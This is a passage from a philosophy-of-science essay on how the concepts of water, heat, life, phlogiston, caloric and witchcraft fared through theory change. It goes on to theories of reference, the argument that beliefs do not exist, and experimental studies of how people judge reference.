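Q is the quantity of heat and m is the mass. In the first equation, ΔT is the change in temperature and c is a number that depends on the substance and is much smaller for mercury than for water. In the second, L is the heat needed to melt a unit of mass, and temperature doesn't appear.

Black could establish all this without deciding what heat was. Many of his successors thought it was a fluid, caloric, which a hot body contained as a sponge contains water. In the 1840s James Joule warmed water by stirring it with paddles driven by falling weights, and found that a fixed amount of work always produced the same rise in temperature. Stirring does to the water exactly what a fire does. Physicists express this by saying that the change in a body's internal energy, U, is the sum of the heat that flows into it and the work done on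 it:

ΔU = Q + W.

It takes about 4,200 joules to warm a kilogram of water by 1 °C, whether the energy comes from a flame or a stirring paddle. The water ends up in the same state either way, so there is no fact about how much *heat* it now contains. On the modern definition, heat is energy in transfer from a hotter body to a colder one, so even hot soup in a perfectly insulated flask contains no heat.

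Few people outside physics use "heat" in its technical sense. Someone who complains about the heat in July means the temperature, and someone who insulates a loft to keep the heat in means stored energy. The bodily sensation differs from both. A steel bench feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because it draws energy out of the skin faster. Physicists had some choice about which of these quantities to call heat. In the 1860s Rudolf Clausius, one of the founders of thermodynamics, still wrote of the heat contained in a body.

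The Churchlands' claim that heat turned out to be molecular motion therefore holds for one everyday use of the word but not for the physicist's. People still agreed that fires are hot and that the sun heats stones, but physicists kept the word while abandoning the everyday idea that heat is something hot things contain. Heat is the weakest of the three cases of survival and comes close to reconstruction.

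### Life without a vital force

People could tell that a dog is alive and a stone is not without a theory of life. Vitalists held that the difference depended on something beyond ordinary chemistry. The English physician Lionel Beale, a late defender of vitalism, drew an absolute line between living and non-living matter. He argued that every living particle known to science came from an earlier living particle, and that life had nothing to do with matter, force or energy.

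In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch shook sea-urchin embryos at the two-cell stage until the cells separated. He reasoned that if an embryo were a machine, each cell should build half an animal. Instead, each grew into a complete larva, smaller than usual. Driesch concluded that no machine could be cut up and leave every piece able to produce the whole. He inferred that something non-material, which he called entelechy, directed development by holding back some chemically possible reactions and releasing others.

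Several discoveries weakened the case for vital forces in general. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground up yeast and found that the juice fermented sugar without any living cells. Max Rubner had kept dogs in a sealed chamber and found that the energy they gave off matched the energy in their food to within about one per cent, which left no extra energy for a vital force to explain. These results did not count against entelechy, since Driesch never claimed that it supplied energy. But he had no laws for it. Entelechy could be used to explain why a whole larva had developed, but not to predict which embryos would recover from which injuries. Biologists later found that almost every cell carries a full copy of the organism's genes and that cells adjust their development to signals from their neighbours, so the kind of machine Driesch had ruled out is possible.

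Biologists abandoned the vital force but kept the concept of life. Opponents of Hans Driesch's vitalism never doubted that the sea urchins he studied were alive. The vital force had been proposed to explain life, so a better explanation could replace it without calling the existence of life into question.

### Viruses and the search for a definition

Biologists have abandoned the vital force but have not agreed on a definition of life. A well-known proposal, adopted by a NASA committee in the 1990s, is that life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". But a mule is sterile and a single rabbit cannot evolve, though both are plainly alive. Definitions based on metabolism need a way to exclude a candle flame, which also takes in fuel and oxygen and gives off waste.

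Viruses are hard to classify as living or nonliving. The tobacco mosaic virus consists of a strand of RNA in a coat of protein. It has no metabolism and cannot make its own proteins. In 1935 Wendell Stanley crystallized it, and the crystals could still infect a plant. Inside a cell, though, the virus multiplies, mutates and evolves. Definitions of life based on evolution tend to include viruses, though a requirement that life be "self-sustaining" may exclude them. Definitions based on metabolism exclude them. Giant viruses make the line look even more arbitrary. Mimivirus, which biologists identified in 2003, has about twice as much DNA as the smallest free-growing bacteria. Virologists can disagree about whether it is alive without disagreeing about anything it does.

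The philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba argued in *Defining 'Life'* (2002) that biologists should stop looking for a definition of life for now, and they used water to show why. Before chemists had a theory of molecules, people could define water only by features such as being wet, transparent and a good solvent. By that standard, nitric acid, which alchemists called *aqua fortis* or "strong water", might pass as a kind of water. Defining water more carefully would not have revealed that it is H2O. Cleland and Chyba think biologists are in the same position, with the added difficulty that all known life on earth descends from a common ancestor. Biologists therefore have only one example, and cannot tell which of its features every living thing must have. They need a general theory of living systems, and probably a second example.

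Edouard Machery, a philosopher of science, is more pessimistic. In his 2012 paper *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life*, he argues that defining life is either impossible or pointless. It is impossible if the definition is meant to capture the folk concept, since psychologists have good evidence that such concepts don't consist of necessary and sufficient conditions. It is pointless if the definition is meant to be scientific, because evolutionary biologists, molecular biologists and researchers on artificial life have different purposes. They will arrive at different definitions, and nobody has a principled way to choose between them.

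The main question is whether life is a single underlying kind that a future theory could discover. Cleland and Chyba hope that it may be, while Machery sees no reason to expect the sciences to converge on one. Finding microbes on another planet that were unrelated to ours could support either view, depending on how much they had in common with life on Earth. Meanwhile, the choice of definition can have practical consequences. In 1976 the two Viking landers tested Martian soil for signs of metabolism, and one of the tests gave the result its designers had specified for life. But another instrument found no clear trace of organic compounds native to the soil, and most scientists relied on their general understanding of living things, rather than the test's criterion, and concluded that the reaction was unusual chemistry.

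The example of water only partly supports Cleland and Chyba. Chemists discovered water's structure without first defining water. But if Malt's students are typical, people who know the formula still don't use it to decide what to call water. Likewise, biologists with a complete theory of living systems might know everything they want to know about viruses, while the rest of us are still unsure whether to call them alive.

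### Clear cases and the edges

All three concepts survived in the sense that most of their clear cases stayed the same while people changed their minds about what water, heat and life are. Rivers still contain water, fires are still hot and dogs are still alive. The changes affected borderline cases, such as heavy water and viruses, and how people would explain what water or life really is. The concept of heat changed more, because physicists also changed the kind of thing the word refers to.

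These concepts could outlast such large errors partly because people could pick out the clear cases without using the false theory. They recognised water by drinking it and washing in it, without relying on the idea that it was an element. By contrast, describing someone's convulsions as demonic possession already assumed the mistaken explanation, even though the convulsions were real.

Clear cases of harm have been less stable than clear cases of water. A broken leg or a burned hand may seem as clear a case of harm as a river is of water, and people recognised both injuries as harms before they knew anything about nerves. But nobody in the history of chemistry changed their mind about whether rivers contain water, whereas many parents once sincerely believed that beating a child did the child good, and many people now regard the same beating as an obvious harm.

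## Concepts that were discarded: phlogiston, caloric and witchcraft

Phlogiston, caloric and witchcraft are the usual examples of discarded concepts, but people did not discard all three equally. Most chemists stopped using phlogiston within about twenty years of Lavoisier's attack on it. Physicists kept caloric until around 1850 and made some correct predictions with it. European judges stopped trying people for witchcraft during the eighteenth century, but close to a billion people still believe in it.

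### Phlogiston

A burning log gives off flame and smoke and leaves a little ash. Georg Stahl, a German physician and chemist of the early eighteenth century, concluded that burning things lose something, which he called phlogiston. He thought metals lost it too. Lead heated in air turns into a dull powder, which chemists called a calx, and heating the powder with charcoal turns it back into lead. In Stahl's explanation, the lead loses its phlogiston and then regains it from the charcoal, which must be full of phlogiston because it burns away almost completely. He explained rusting as a slower form of the same loss. The English chemist Joseph Priestley explained breathing in a similar way. He thought a candle goes out under a glass jar, and a mouse dies there, because each fills the air with phlogiston and the air can hold only so much.

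These chemists were right that burning, rusting and breathing are processes of one kind. Their difficulty was that lead gains nearly 8 per cent in weight when it turns into calx, though it has supposedly lost something. A few of them suggested that phlogiston weighs less than nothing. Others gave the more sensible answer that a metal takes in something from the air while it gives up its phlogiston, so the weight gain alone did not refute them.

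In 1774 Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and got mercury back without using any charcoal. The calx also gave off a gas in which a candle burned fiercely. He called it *dephlogisticated air*, meaning air with so little phlogiston that it could take up a great deal. Lavoisier heated mercury for twelve days in contact with 50 cubic inches of air, and 7 or 8 cubic inches disappeared while red calx formed on the metal. When he heated the calx more strongly, 45 grains of it gave 41½ grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of Priestley's gas. The calx was therefore mercury combined with part of the air, which Lavoisier named oxygen. He held that oxygen joins a body in every process where Stahl had supposed that phlogiston leaves it.

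Priestley thought he could produce phlogiston. When he heated lead calx in hydrogen, the hydrogen disappeared as lead formed, so he concluded that hydrogen was phlogiston. Lavoisier answered that the hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the calx to make water. Priestley had not noticed this water because he did the experiment over a trough of water.

Philip Kitcher argues that Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" sometimes referred to oxygen. When Priestley reported that he had breathed some and that his chest felt light and easy afterwards, he meant the gas he had inhaled, which was oxygen. The phrase referred to nothing when he used it to mean air from which phlogiston had been removed, because phlogiston does not exist. If Kitcher is right, Priestley could say true things about oxygen in the vocabulary of a false theory, even though the word "phlogiston" never referred to anything.

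Chang argues that the evidence of the 1780s did not compel chemists to drop phlogiston, and that they had just as much reason to drop oxygen a few decades later. The historian Michael Gordin, reviewing Chang's book, called the revision he proposes "total and disturbing". Lavoisier believed that oxygen gas was a compound of "oxygen base" and caloric, and that oxygen made acids acidic. His 1789 table of elements includes the "muriatic radical", which he supposed combined with oxygen to form what chemists now call hydrochloric acid, but that acid contains no oxygen. Chemists gave up both beliefs within fifty years of his death but continued to talk about oxygen.

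Chang also thinks chemistry lost something along with phlogiston. Phlogiston chemists explained why metals resemble one another by saying that all of them are rich in phlogiston, and Lavoisier's followers had no alternative explanation. Physicists supplied one only at the end of the nineteenth century, when they found that metals contain electrons that are free to move. In 1926 the American chemist Gilbert Lewis compared phlogiston with electrons, because a metal does lose electrons when it combines with oxygen. The British chemist William Odling had compared it with energy in 1871. He wrote that Stahl's followers had understood that fuels contain energy, and that Lavoisier had wrongly placed this energy in the oxygen.

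But electrons and energy are different things, and phlogiston doesn't closely match either. Odling's criticism of Lavoisier also looks doubtful now. Methane gives out more than three times as much heat per gram as sugar does, but the two give out nearly the same amount per gram of oxygen used. The energy belongs to the fuel and the oxygen together, and if we had to assign it to one of them, oxygen would be at least as good a choice as the fuel. Chemists could have kept the word "phlogiston" only by choosing one part of Stahl's idea and discarding the rest, and Lewis and Odling would have chosen different parts.

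### Caloric

Lavoisier and three colleagues introduced the word "caloric" in 1787 for a weightless fluid whose particles repel one another and cling to ordinary matter. This fluid let them explain why things expand when heated and why heat spreads from hot bodies to cold ones. They explained Joseph Black's latent heat as caloric that had combined with a substance and no longer affected a thermometer.

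The theory's most impressive success concerned sound. A sound wave is a moving region of squeezed air, and its speed u depends on how strongly the air resists squeezing and on how dense it is:

u = √(stiffness / density).

Newton used Boyle's law, according to which squeezing air into 1 per cent less space raises its pressure by 1 per cent. This makes the stiffness equal to the pressure. At 0 °C and ordinary atmospheric pressure, air has a pressure of 101,325 pascals and a density of 1.293 kilograms per cubic metre, so Newton's formula gives

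u = √(101,325 / 1.293) ≈ 280 metres per second.

The measured speed is 331 metres per second. The historian Bernard Finn describes more than a century of attempts to close the gap between this figure and Newton's prediction in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* (1964). Newton himself proposed that sound crosses the solid particles of air instantly, so that only the spaces between them slow it down.

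Pierre-Simon Laplace had found the real reason by 1802. Boyle's law holds only if the temperature stays the same, but air gets warmer when something squeezes it, and a sound wave squeezes it too quickly for the heat to escape. A squeeze of 1 per cent warms air at 0 °C by about 1.1 degrees, which adds a further 0.4 per cent to the pressure. The stiffness is therefore 1.4 times the pressure, and

u = √(1.4 × 101,325 / 1.293) ≈ 331 metres per second,

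or Newton's figure multiplied by √1.4. The number 1.4 is a ratio between two amounts of heat. Air that is free to expand needs 1.4 times as much heat to warm by one degree as the same air in a rigid container. Laplace explained this by saying that some caloric becomes latent when air expands, and that squeezing the air forces it out again. On the modern explanation, expanding air uses up energy by pushing its surroundings back, and whatever squeezes the air returns that energy to it.

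Laplace worked on this problem for years after the experiment that many textbooks treat as the end of caloric. In 1798 Count Rumford, who ran the arsenal in Munich, reported that he had used horses to turn a blunt borer against a brass cannon blank in a box of cold water. After two and a half hours nearly nineteen pounds of water boiled, and the metal kept giving out heat for as long as the horses kept walking. Rumford argued that heat could not be a substance, because a substance would have run out. But nobody knew how much caloric a lump of brass contained, and Rumford had no rival theory that made quantitative predictions.

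Joule's stirring experiments of the 1840s did supply a number, the fixed rate at which work turns into heat. This was hard to reconcile with caloric, which could move or be hidden but whose total amount was supposed to stay the same. Joule did more than anyone else to discredit caloric, but he also used his figure to calculate how much air warms when compressed, and he announced in 1847 that the result confirmed Laplace's correction.

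### How much the success of caloric proves

Scientific realists hold that a theory's success gives us good reason to think that it is roughly true and that its central terms refer to real things. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, the philosopher Larry Laudan (1981) answered with a list of successful theories whose central terms, by present standards, referred to nothing, including the theories of phlogiston, caloric and several kinds of ether. He also described theories that did poorly even though their central terms referred to real things. Atomic theory worked so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned it, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents did poorly for about thirty years.

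In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, Stathis Psillos defends realism by first excluding some discarded theories from consideration. He excludes theories that predicted nothing beyond what they were built to fit, and theories from immature sciences, such as the medicine of the four humours. He concedes that the caloric theory passes both tests, so he divides it into parts and claims that its successes came from the parts physicists still accept. In an earlier paper, *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat* (1994), he had argued that the laws of calorimetry and of rapid compression did not depend on heat being a substance.

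Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replies that beliefs about material caloric were central to the theory's successes. He adds that when scientists preserve part of an old theory, this does not show that the part is true. The Victorian historian of science William Whewell had made a similar point about Laplace's account of gases, which he said went "entirely upon the materiality of heat".

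The history of the speed of sound gives some support to both sides. Laplace's 1802 explanation needs only the premise that air warms when squeezed, and his final calculation, in 1823, used a directly measured ratio of 1.3748. Finn regards that calculation as essentially independent of any theory of heat, which supports Psillos. But Laplace had obtained his first good figure, in 1816, from assumptions about caloric. Two French experimenters had found that when they raised the pressure of air by 36 per cent, the heat it gave off rose by only 24 per cent. Laplace divided 36 by 24 to get a ratio of 1.5, which gave a speed of 345 metres per second against a measured 337. But the measurement of heat was wrong. Finn points out that the second figure should also have been 36, which would have given a ratio of 1 and no correction. The caloric theory succeeded here by luck, so neither side can make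 much use of that success.

Kyle Stanford (2003) has a more general complaint about defences like that of Psillos, which he calls "Pyrrhic victories". Philosophers use today's science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its successes, so it is no surprise that they pick the same parts both times. This method would not have helped someone in 1820 decide which parts of the caloric theory to trust. Dubian Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, is more hopeful, and argues that basic standards of historical accuracy are robust enough for choosing between rival readings of the caloric case.

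The dispute matters for the concept of harm, which people also use to predict behaviour. Laudan's examples show that a concept can be useful for prediction without naming anything real. His reverse examples suggest that philosophers might fail for centuries to produce a good theory of harm even though harm exists.

### Witchcraft

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s and published his account of their beliefs in 1937. His best-known example is a granary, a heavy grain store on wooden posts, that collapses and injures the people underneath. The Azande knew that termites eat wooden posts, and that people sit under granaries to get out of the sun. They used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell just when *these* people were sitting there. They compared witchcraft to the second spear that hits an elephant, because it and the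 termites caused the damage together.

Oxygen and phlogiston were rival answers to one question, but for the Azande, termites and witchcraft answer different questions. A Zande already accepts that termites made a granary collapse, and he invokes witchcraft to explain why it collapsed when particular people were sitting under it. Teaching him more about termites would not refute him. A European who calls the accident a coincidence is saying that this further question has no answer. People can therefore lose a concept without getting a better explanation, if they come to think that there was nothing left to explain.

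The Azande also used witchcraft to decide whom to blame. A sick man would put the names of neighbours who might bear him a grudge to an oracle, which meant giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. The accused neighbour usually said that he had meant no harm, and blew water over the chicken's wing to show goodwill. *Witchcraft beliefs around the world* (Gershman, 2022) defines witchcraft as an ability to cause harm intentionally by supernatural means. An accusation of witchcraft is therefore an accusation of harm, which makes witchcraft the closest of the three concepts to a value concept.

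European courts executed some 40,000 to 50,000 people for witchcraft between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries. Judges often doubted the evidence before they doubted that witches existed. In 1611 and 1612 the Spanish inquisitor Alonso de Salazar Frías questioned about 1,800 people in and around the Basque country, many of whom had confessed, and reported that he could not establish a single act of witchcraft. The Inquisition then tightened its rules of proof. In Britain, an Act of 1735 abolished the crime of witchcraft and made it an offence to *pretend* to magical powers, punishable by a year in prison. The law still recognised a victim, now the customer who had paid for a useless spell.

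Outside the courts, belief in witchcraft remains common. Gershman combined surveys of more than 140,000 people in 95 countries and territories from between 2008 and 2017. Over 40 per cent said they believed in the evil eye or in people who can cast harmful curses or spells. The share ranged from 9 per cent in Sweden to 90 per cent in Tunisia. *Spells, curses and ways to see the future*, a report for the Pew Research Center by Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2025), gives newer figures for 35 countries. In Ghana 87 per cent of adults believed that spells, curses or other magic can influence people's lives, compared with 30 per cent in the United States and about a fifth in Sweden and Japan.

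In Kenya, 24 per cent said yes to the first question, according to figures that Gershman gave Newsweek, and at least 70 per cent said yes to the second. The second question is broader and does not mention harm, so the difference should not be read as a rise in belief. Even small differences in wording matter. In *Dementia Awareness Challenges in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a survey in Ghana, about 45 per cent of participants said they believed in witchcraft, while 57 per cent said that it worked and could do harm.

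Gershman found that, within a given country, people with more than a secondary education were only about 7 percentage points less likely to believe in witchcraft than people with primary education or less. He also found that belief is more common in countries where courts and police are weak, though this correlation cannot show which causes which. Anthropologists have long suggested that fear of witches, and of being taken for one, discourages misbehaviour where the state does not. If they are right, a concept can stay in use because it serves a lasting human purpose, even if it refers to nothing real.

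### What people kept

People gave up the concepts of phlogiston, caloric and witchcraft but kept talking about the things they had wanted to explain with them, just as they kept talking about life after biologists gave up the vital force.

| What people kept | What they dropped | How scientists explain it now |
|---|---|---|
| Burning | Phlogiston | Combination with oxygen |
| Heat | Caloric | Energy, and its passage from hot things to cold |
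| Life | Vital force | The chemistry of cells |
| Misfortune and malice | Witchcraft | Illness, accident and chance on one side, ordinary ill will on the other |

The table suggests that people continue to accept the phenomenon but stop claiming that whatever was posited to explain it exists. They do not forget the discarded concept. *Conceptual Corruption* (2022), a chapter on whether concepts can disappear, points out that we still need the word "phlogiston" to say that there is no such thing.

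Plenty of posits survive, which is one reason to distrust the rule. Oxygen was as much a posit as phlogiston in the 1780s, and atoms and genes also began as posits. Some apparent phenomena have disappeared, too. For centuries people thought they could see maggots arise from rotting meat without parents. If we call something a phenomenon only because it survived, the rule is true by definition and we can't use it to predict which concepts will survive.

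Wayne Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns that scientists can hide a radical change by keeping a term or hide a continuity by dropping one, and he asks what we would now be saying if physicists had kept "caloric". One possible answer comes from the British physicist Hugh Callendar, who proposed in 1911 that the caloric in the theory of steam engines had really been entropy. Entropy passes from hot bodies to cold ones along with heat, and its total stays the same in an ideal engine. But friction creates entropy, as it did in Rumford's cannon, so Callendar too would have had to give up the idea that the amount of caloric never changes.

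Chang's account of why some objects of science persist partly supports the rule. He thinks they last when people can go on doing the things that gave the word its use. Anyone can still heat red calx of mercury and collect a gas in which a candle flares up, so "oxygen" kept its use while Lavoisier's theory of it collapsed. Temperature likewise survived several theories of heat because people still needed thermometers. If Chang is right, we should expect burning and heat to last. But anyone can also still turn a calx into metal with charcoal, so by the same standard phlogiston could have lasted. Chang blames its loss on scientists' habit of allowing only one theory at a time. We can therefore use his account to identify which concepts people could have kept, but which ones they did keep also depended a good deal on their choices.

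However, the pairing is not purely hindsight. As with water, both sides could identify the clear cases without the disputed explanation, and we can test for that before a dispute is over. Priestley and Lavoisier agreed about which candles were burning, and Evans-Pritchard and the Azande agreed that a granary had fallen on people. Chemists had already drawn the distinction for heat when Lavoisier and his colleagues coined "caloric", partly to separate the supposed fluid from the sensation it causes. If they had kept calling both "heat", later physicists might well have announced that heat does not exist. The test works less well for parentless maggots, because nearly everyone accepted them for a long time. We can use it to show that a phenomenon does not depend on one side's theory, but both sides may share the same mistake.

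The test gives a mixed result when applied to harm. Suppose a woman in 1600 says that her neighbour killed her baby by witchcraft. A modern doctor would agree that the baby died, that the death was terrible, and that the neighbour may have wished the mother ill. But he would deny that the neighbour had harmed the baby, because "she harmed him" is a causal claim as well as an evaluation, and the causal claim was false. If the court then hanged the neighbour, he would say that the judges, who believed they were punishing a harm, had gravely harmed her.

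## Whether a word still refers when the theory behind it was false

The modern doctor would probably say that there were never any witches. But he could also say that there were witches, and that they were ordinary women whom everyone else was wrong about. People said something like this about whales when they learned that whales are not fish. Which reply is right seems to depend on what "witch" refers to, and philosophers have two main theories of how words get their reference.

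### Two theories of reference

On the *descriptive theory*, competent speakers associate a description with a word, and the word refers to whatever fits that description uniquely or best. If nothing fits well enough, the word is empty, meaning it refers to nothing. "Witch" is empty on this theory because nobody can harm people by supernatural means. Nearly all philosophers held some version of the descriptive theory until the 1970s.

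The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued against the descriptive theory with a story about Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Many people know nothing else about Gödel. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt really found the proof, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. The description "the man who proved the theorem" would then fit Schmidt, so according to the descriptive theory, people who say "Gödel" would be talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought this was plainly wrong, because they would still be talking about Gödel and would simply have a false belief about him.

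According to the *causal-historical theory*, a word refers to the particular thing it was first applied to. Other people learn the word from the first speaker and pass it on to later speakers. As Kripke wanted, it still refers to that thing even if the description speakers now associate with the word is entirely false.

Hilary Putnam made a similar case about "water" with a thought experiment set in 1750. The lakes on a planet called Twin Earth contain a liquid he called XYZ, short for a long chemical formula, and nobody on either planet could yet tell it from H2O. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth associate the same descriptions with "water". Putnam held that the first man's word still refers to H2O and his double's to XYZ, because those are the liquids their communities drank and named. If he was right, the descriptions a speaker associates with a word do not settle what it refers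 to. Most participants in the experiment by Tobia and colleagues, however, did not fully agree with him.

### What each theory does with a mistake

The two theories agree about most ordinary speech, because most things people call water both fit the usual description and are H2O. They disagree when a widely held belief is false, such as Lavoisier's belief that oxygen made acids acidic. If that belief was part of the description that fixed the reference of "oxygen", his word referred to nothing. If the word referred to what he first applied it to, it referred to the gas from the red calx of mercury, and he was wrong about that gas.

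Each theory can give more than one verdict. David Lewis, who defended a descriptive theory, allowed that a word could refer to something that fitted its description only approximately, which leaves open how close the fit must be. On the causal-historical theory, some words may still fail to refer, since there may have been nothing at the start of the chain. McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, imagines the chemist Johann Becher, whose ideas Stahl developed, pointing at some rust and at the smoke from a fire and calling both "phlogiston". McCormick says that Becher would have named nothing, because no one substance is released in both cases. But burning and rusting both involve combining with oxygen, so if Becher meant to name a process, he would have succeeded. Whether he meant a process or a substance depends on how he would have described it.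 The causal-historical theory therefore seems to need at least a little description at the moment of naming.

### The argument that there are no beliefs

Philosophers have used these theories to argue about whether race, moral goodness and scientific progress are real. The best-known example is the case for eliminative materialism, which Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, set out in six steps:

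1. Commonsense psychology is an empirical theory, and "belief" is one of its central terms.
2. The theory is false and radically misleading.
3. A theoretical term refers to whatever has most of the properties its theory specifies, so the central terms of a radically misleading theory refer to nothing.
4. So "belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.
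6. So there are no beliefs.

William Lycan accepted the first premise and thought the second might well be true, but he rejected the third. He was willing to "decide that we were just wrong about a lot of things" without concluding that we had stopped talking about belief. He favoured the causal-historical theory and expected "belief" to refer to some kind of information-bearing state that only a mature psychology would describe. On that view, step 4 is false and step 5 leads to the conclusion that beliefs exist.

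In 1983 Stich had argued for eliminating belief, and Lycan's reply led him to investigate which theory of reference was correct. Cohnitz (2007) reports in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?* that Stich then asked people whether Democritus, the ancient Greek who believed in atoms, was talking about the same things as modern scientists, given what each had said about them. He asked a similar question about Mendel and genes. He dropped the project after about a hundred responses because people agreed on very little and he could find no principle behind their answers.

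At first Stich concluded that the dispute over whether beliefs exist was pointless, because ordinary ideas about reference either leave open whether "belief" refers to anything or settle it only by historical accident. John Searle and Christopher Gauker convinced him that this reasoning was flawed. It would also make it pointless to ask whether black holes exist, which physicists investigate without first settling on a theory of reference.

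Stich later explained, with Michael Bishop, what had gone wrong at step 5. The step looks trivial, and Bishop and Stich agree that a relation between words and things can count as reference only if it makes step 5 true. But the eliminativist claimed in step 3 that reference consists in fitting most of a description, so he must show that this relation makes step 5 true. Lycan must show the same for being at the start of a causal chain. The two relations don't always connect a word with the same things, so at most one of them can be reference, and Bishop and Stich found nobody who had tried to show which. Until someone does, we can't conclude that there are no beliefs just because nothing fits what people believe about them.

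Whales illustrate the gap. Suppose people once described a whale as a huge fish, and a word refers only to what fits its description exactly. Then "whale" referred to nothing and, by the analogue of step 5, there were no whales. Nobody would accept this. We would conclude instead that reference does not require an exact fit, using what we know about whales to test the theory of reference. The eliminativist needs to argue in the other direction, from a theory of reference to a conclusion about what exists.

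Cohnitz thinks philosophers can fill the gap by testing a theory of reference on the many words whose application nobody disputes. If the theory did well there, they could rely on it for "belief". Bishop replies that theories of reference would then decide only a small minority of cases, after some other method had decided the rest. Cohnitz answers that those few may be the interesting ones. This is fair, but the settled cases do not all support the same theory. "Whale" supports a theory that tolerates a good deal of error, while "witch" supports a stricter one.

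### What the experiments found

Kripke relied on his own sense of whom people mean by "Gödel". In 2004 Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stich published a test of whether others share it. They also discuss the test in *Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009). Students in the United States and at the University of Hong Kong, all fluent in English, read stories modelled on Kripke's. In one, John has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem, but another man proved it and Gödel took the credit. Participants had to say which of the two men John is talking about when he says "Gödel".

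For each story, most of the Americans gave the causal-historical answer, as Kripke had, and most of the Hong Kong students gave the descriptive one. But as many as 45 per cent of the Americans gave the descriptive answer to one story, and over 30 per cent of the Hong Kong students sometimes gave the causal-historical one.

One could accommodate this result by saying that words refer differently for different people. "Beliefs exist" could then be true when one person says it and false when another does, much as "it's noon" can be true in New York and false in Paris. Mallon and colleagues consider this absurd. Hardly anyone knows which group they or others belong to, so nobody could tell whether two people were disagreeing or talking past each other. They think philosophers should stop drawing conclusions about what exists from theories of reference. But they call their evidence preliminary,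 and it concerns proper names, whereas the words at issue here stand for kinds.

For words like "cat" and "water" the evidence is also mixed. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, review a 1996 study by Nick Braisby and colleagues, in which only 58 per cent of responses in one experiment and 76 per cent in another matched the causal-historical theory. A significant number of participants gave the same verdict on two incompatible statements, for instance that Tibby is a cat but not a mammal, and that Tibby is not a cat but a robot controlled from Mars. Genone and Lombrozo (2012), in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, found in two experiments that the same people drew on both descriptions and causal history. This is evidence against the idea that some people simply go by descriptions and others by causal history.

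Such results have two obvious explanations. On a *hybrid* theory, a word has a single meaning, and both its description and its history help to fix what it refers to. On an *ambiguity* theory, the word has two meanings. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, defend the ambiguity theory with their own experiments. They argue that a word for a natural kind can take a descriptive reading in one conversation and a causal-historical reading in another, so the descriptive and causal-historical theories of reference are both in a sense correct.

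Michael Devitt, a longtime defender of the causal-historical theory, and Brian Porter hoped that a better test would vindicate it. They doubted that people's opinions about reference are good evidence about reference, partly because small changes in a question's wording can change the answers. So they tried to get people to use a word rather than talk about it. They adapted a story that Nichols and colleagues had used about the catoblepas, an animal that medieval writers described as a bull with scales, poisonous breath and a head too heavy to lift. In the story, historians discover that the descriptions came from people who had seen wildebeest and misunderstood what they saw.

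| Task | Participants | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say what textbooks should say about catoblepas | 80 | 30 treated them as real, 23 as non-existent, 27 unclear |
| Judge "Catoblepas were real animals that were falsely described" | 38 | 89% "true" |
| Judge "Catoblepas did not really exist" | 40 | 82.5% "true" |
| Judge both statements, one after the other | 62 | 31 contradicted themselves |
| Choose which of two such statements is true | 40 | 22 chose "did really exist", 16 "did not", 2 both |

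People tended to agree with whichever statement they saw first. One participant in the first task wrote that the animals were actually wildebeest, "so there is no such thing as Catoblepas".

These results seem to support the ambiguity theory, since people may have picked whichever meaning made the statement true. But Devitt and Porter point out that participants were very confident, averaging above 8 out of 10, and showed no awareness of two meanings when explaining their contradictory answers. In a 2009 experiment by Jussi Jylkkä and colleagues, only 17 per cent of participants chose "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" when offered that option. *Fake gnus!*, a 2021 paper, argues that the experiments do not support the ambiguity theory at all, and that the standard arguments against the descriptive theory work equally well against the ambiguity theory. It also cites a test of Kripke's.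 We would expect some other languages to have separate words for the two meanings of "bank", a riverside and a place that keeps money. If "water" had two meanings, we should expect some languages to have a separate word for each of those too.

Devitt and Porter also came to doubt their own experiment, because participants had first seen the word "catoblepas" only a minute earlier, so it had no settled use in their language for the experiment to reveal. They suspect that many earlier tests have the same fault, because those tests used unfamiliar words or fantastic stories.

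They think different words work differently. Biologists use "echidna" for whatever shares the underlying nature of certain animals, and the rest of us borrow the word from them. "Water" and "salmon" serve practical needs such as drinking and eating, so familiar descriptions probably do much to determine what they refer to. If this is right, "harm" and "fairness" probably depend heavily on descriptions too, since their uses are mainly practical. That would make them more vulnerable to error than "echidna". How vulnerable depends on the description, however, and new science often leaves practical descriptions unchanged, as it did with water.

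### Choosing whether to keep "free will"

Nichols applies the ambiguity theory to free will. Most participants in the studies he cites say that people in a deterministic universe, where earlier events fix every choice, would have no free will. He takes this as evidence that the ordinary concept of free will requires undetermined choices, though other researchers dispute this. He then assumes, for the sake of argument, that nobody makes undetermined choices. In that case, we could say that free will does not exist, as we say of witches, or that it isn't what we thought, as we say of whales. Nichols thinks both statements can be true, because speakers use the descriptive convention in the first and the causal-historical convention in the second. He adds that we might "appeal to practical interests in deciding which convention to adopt and impose".

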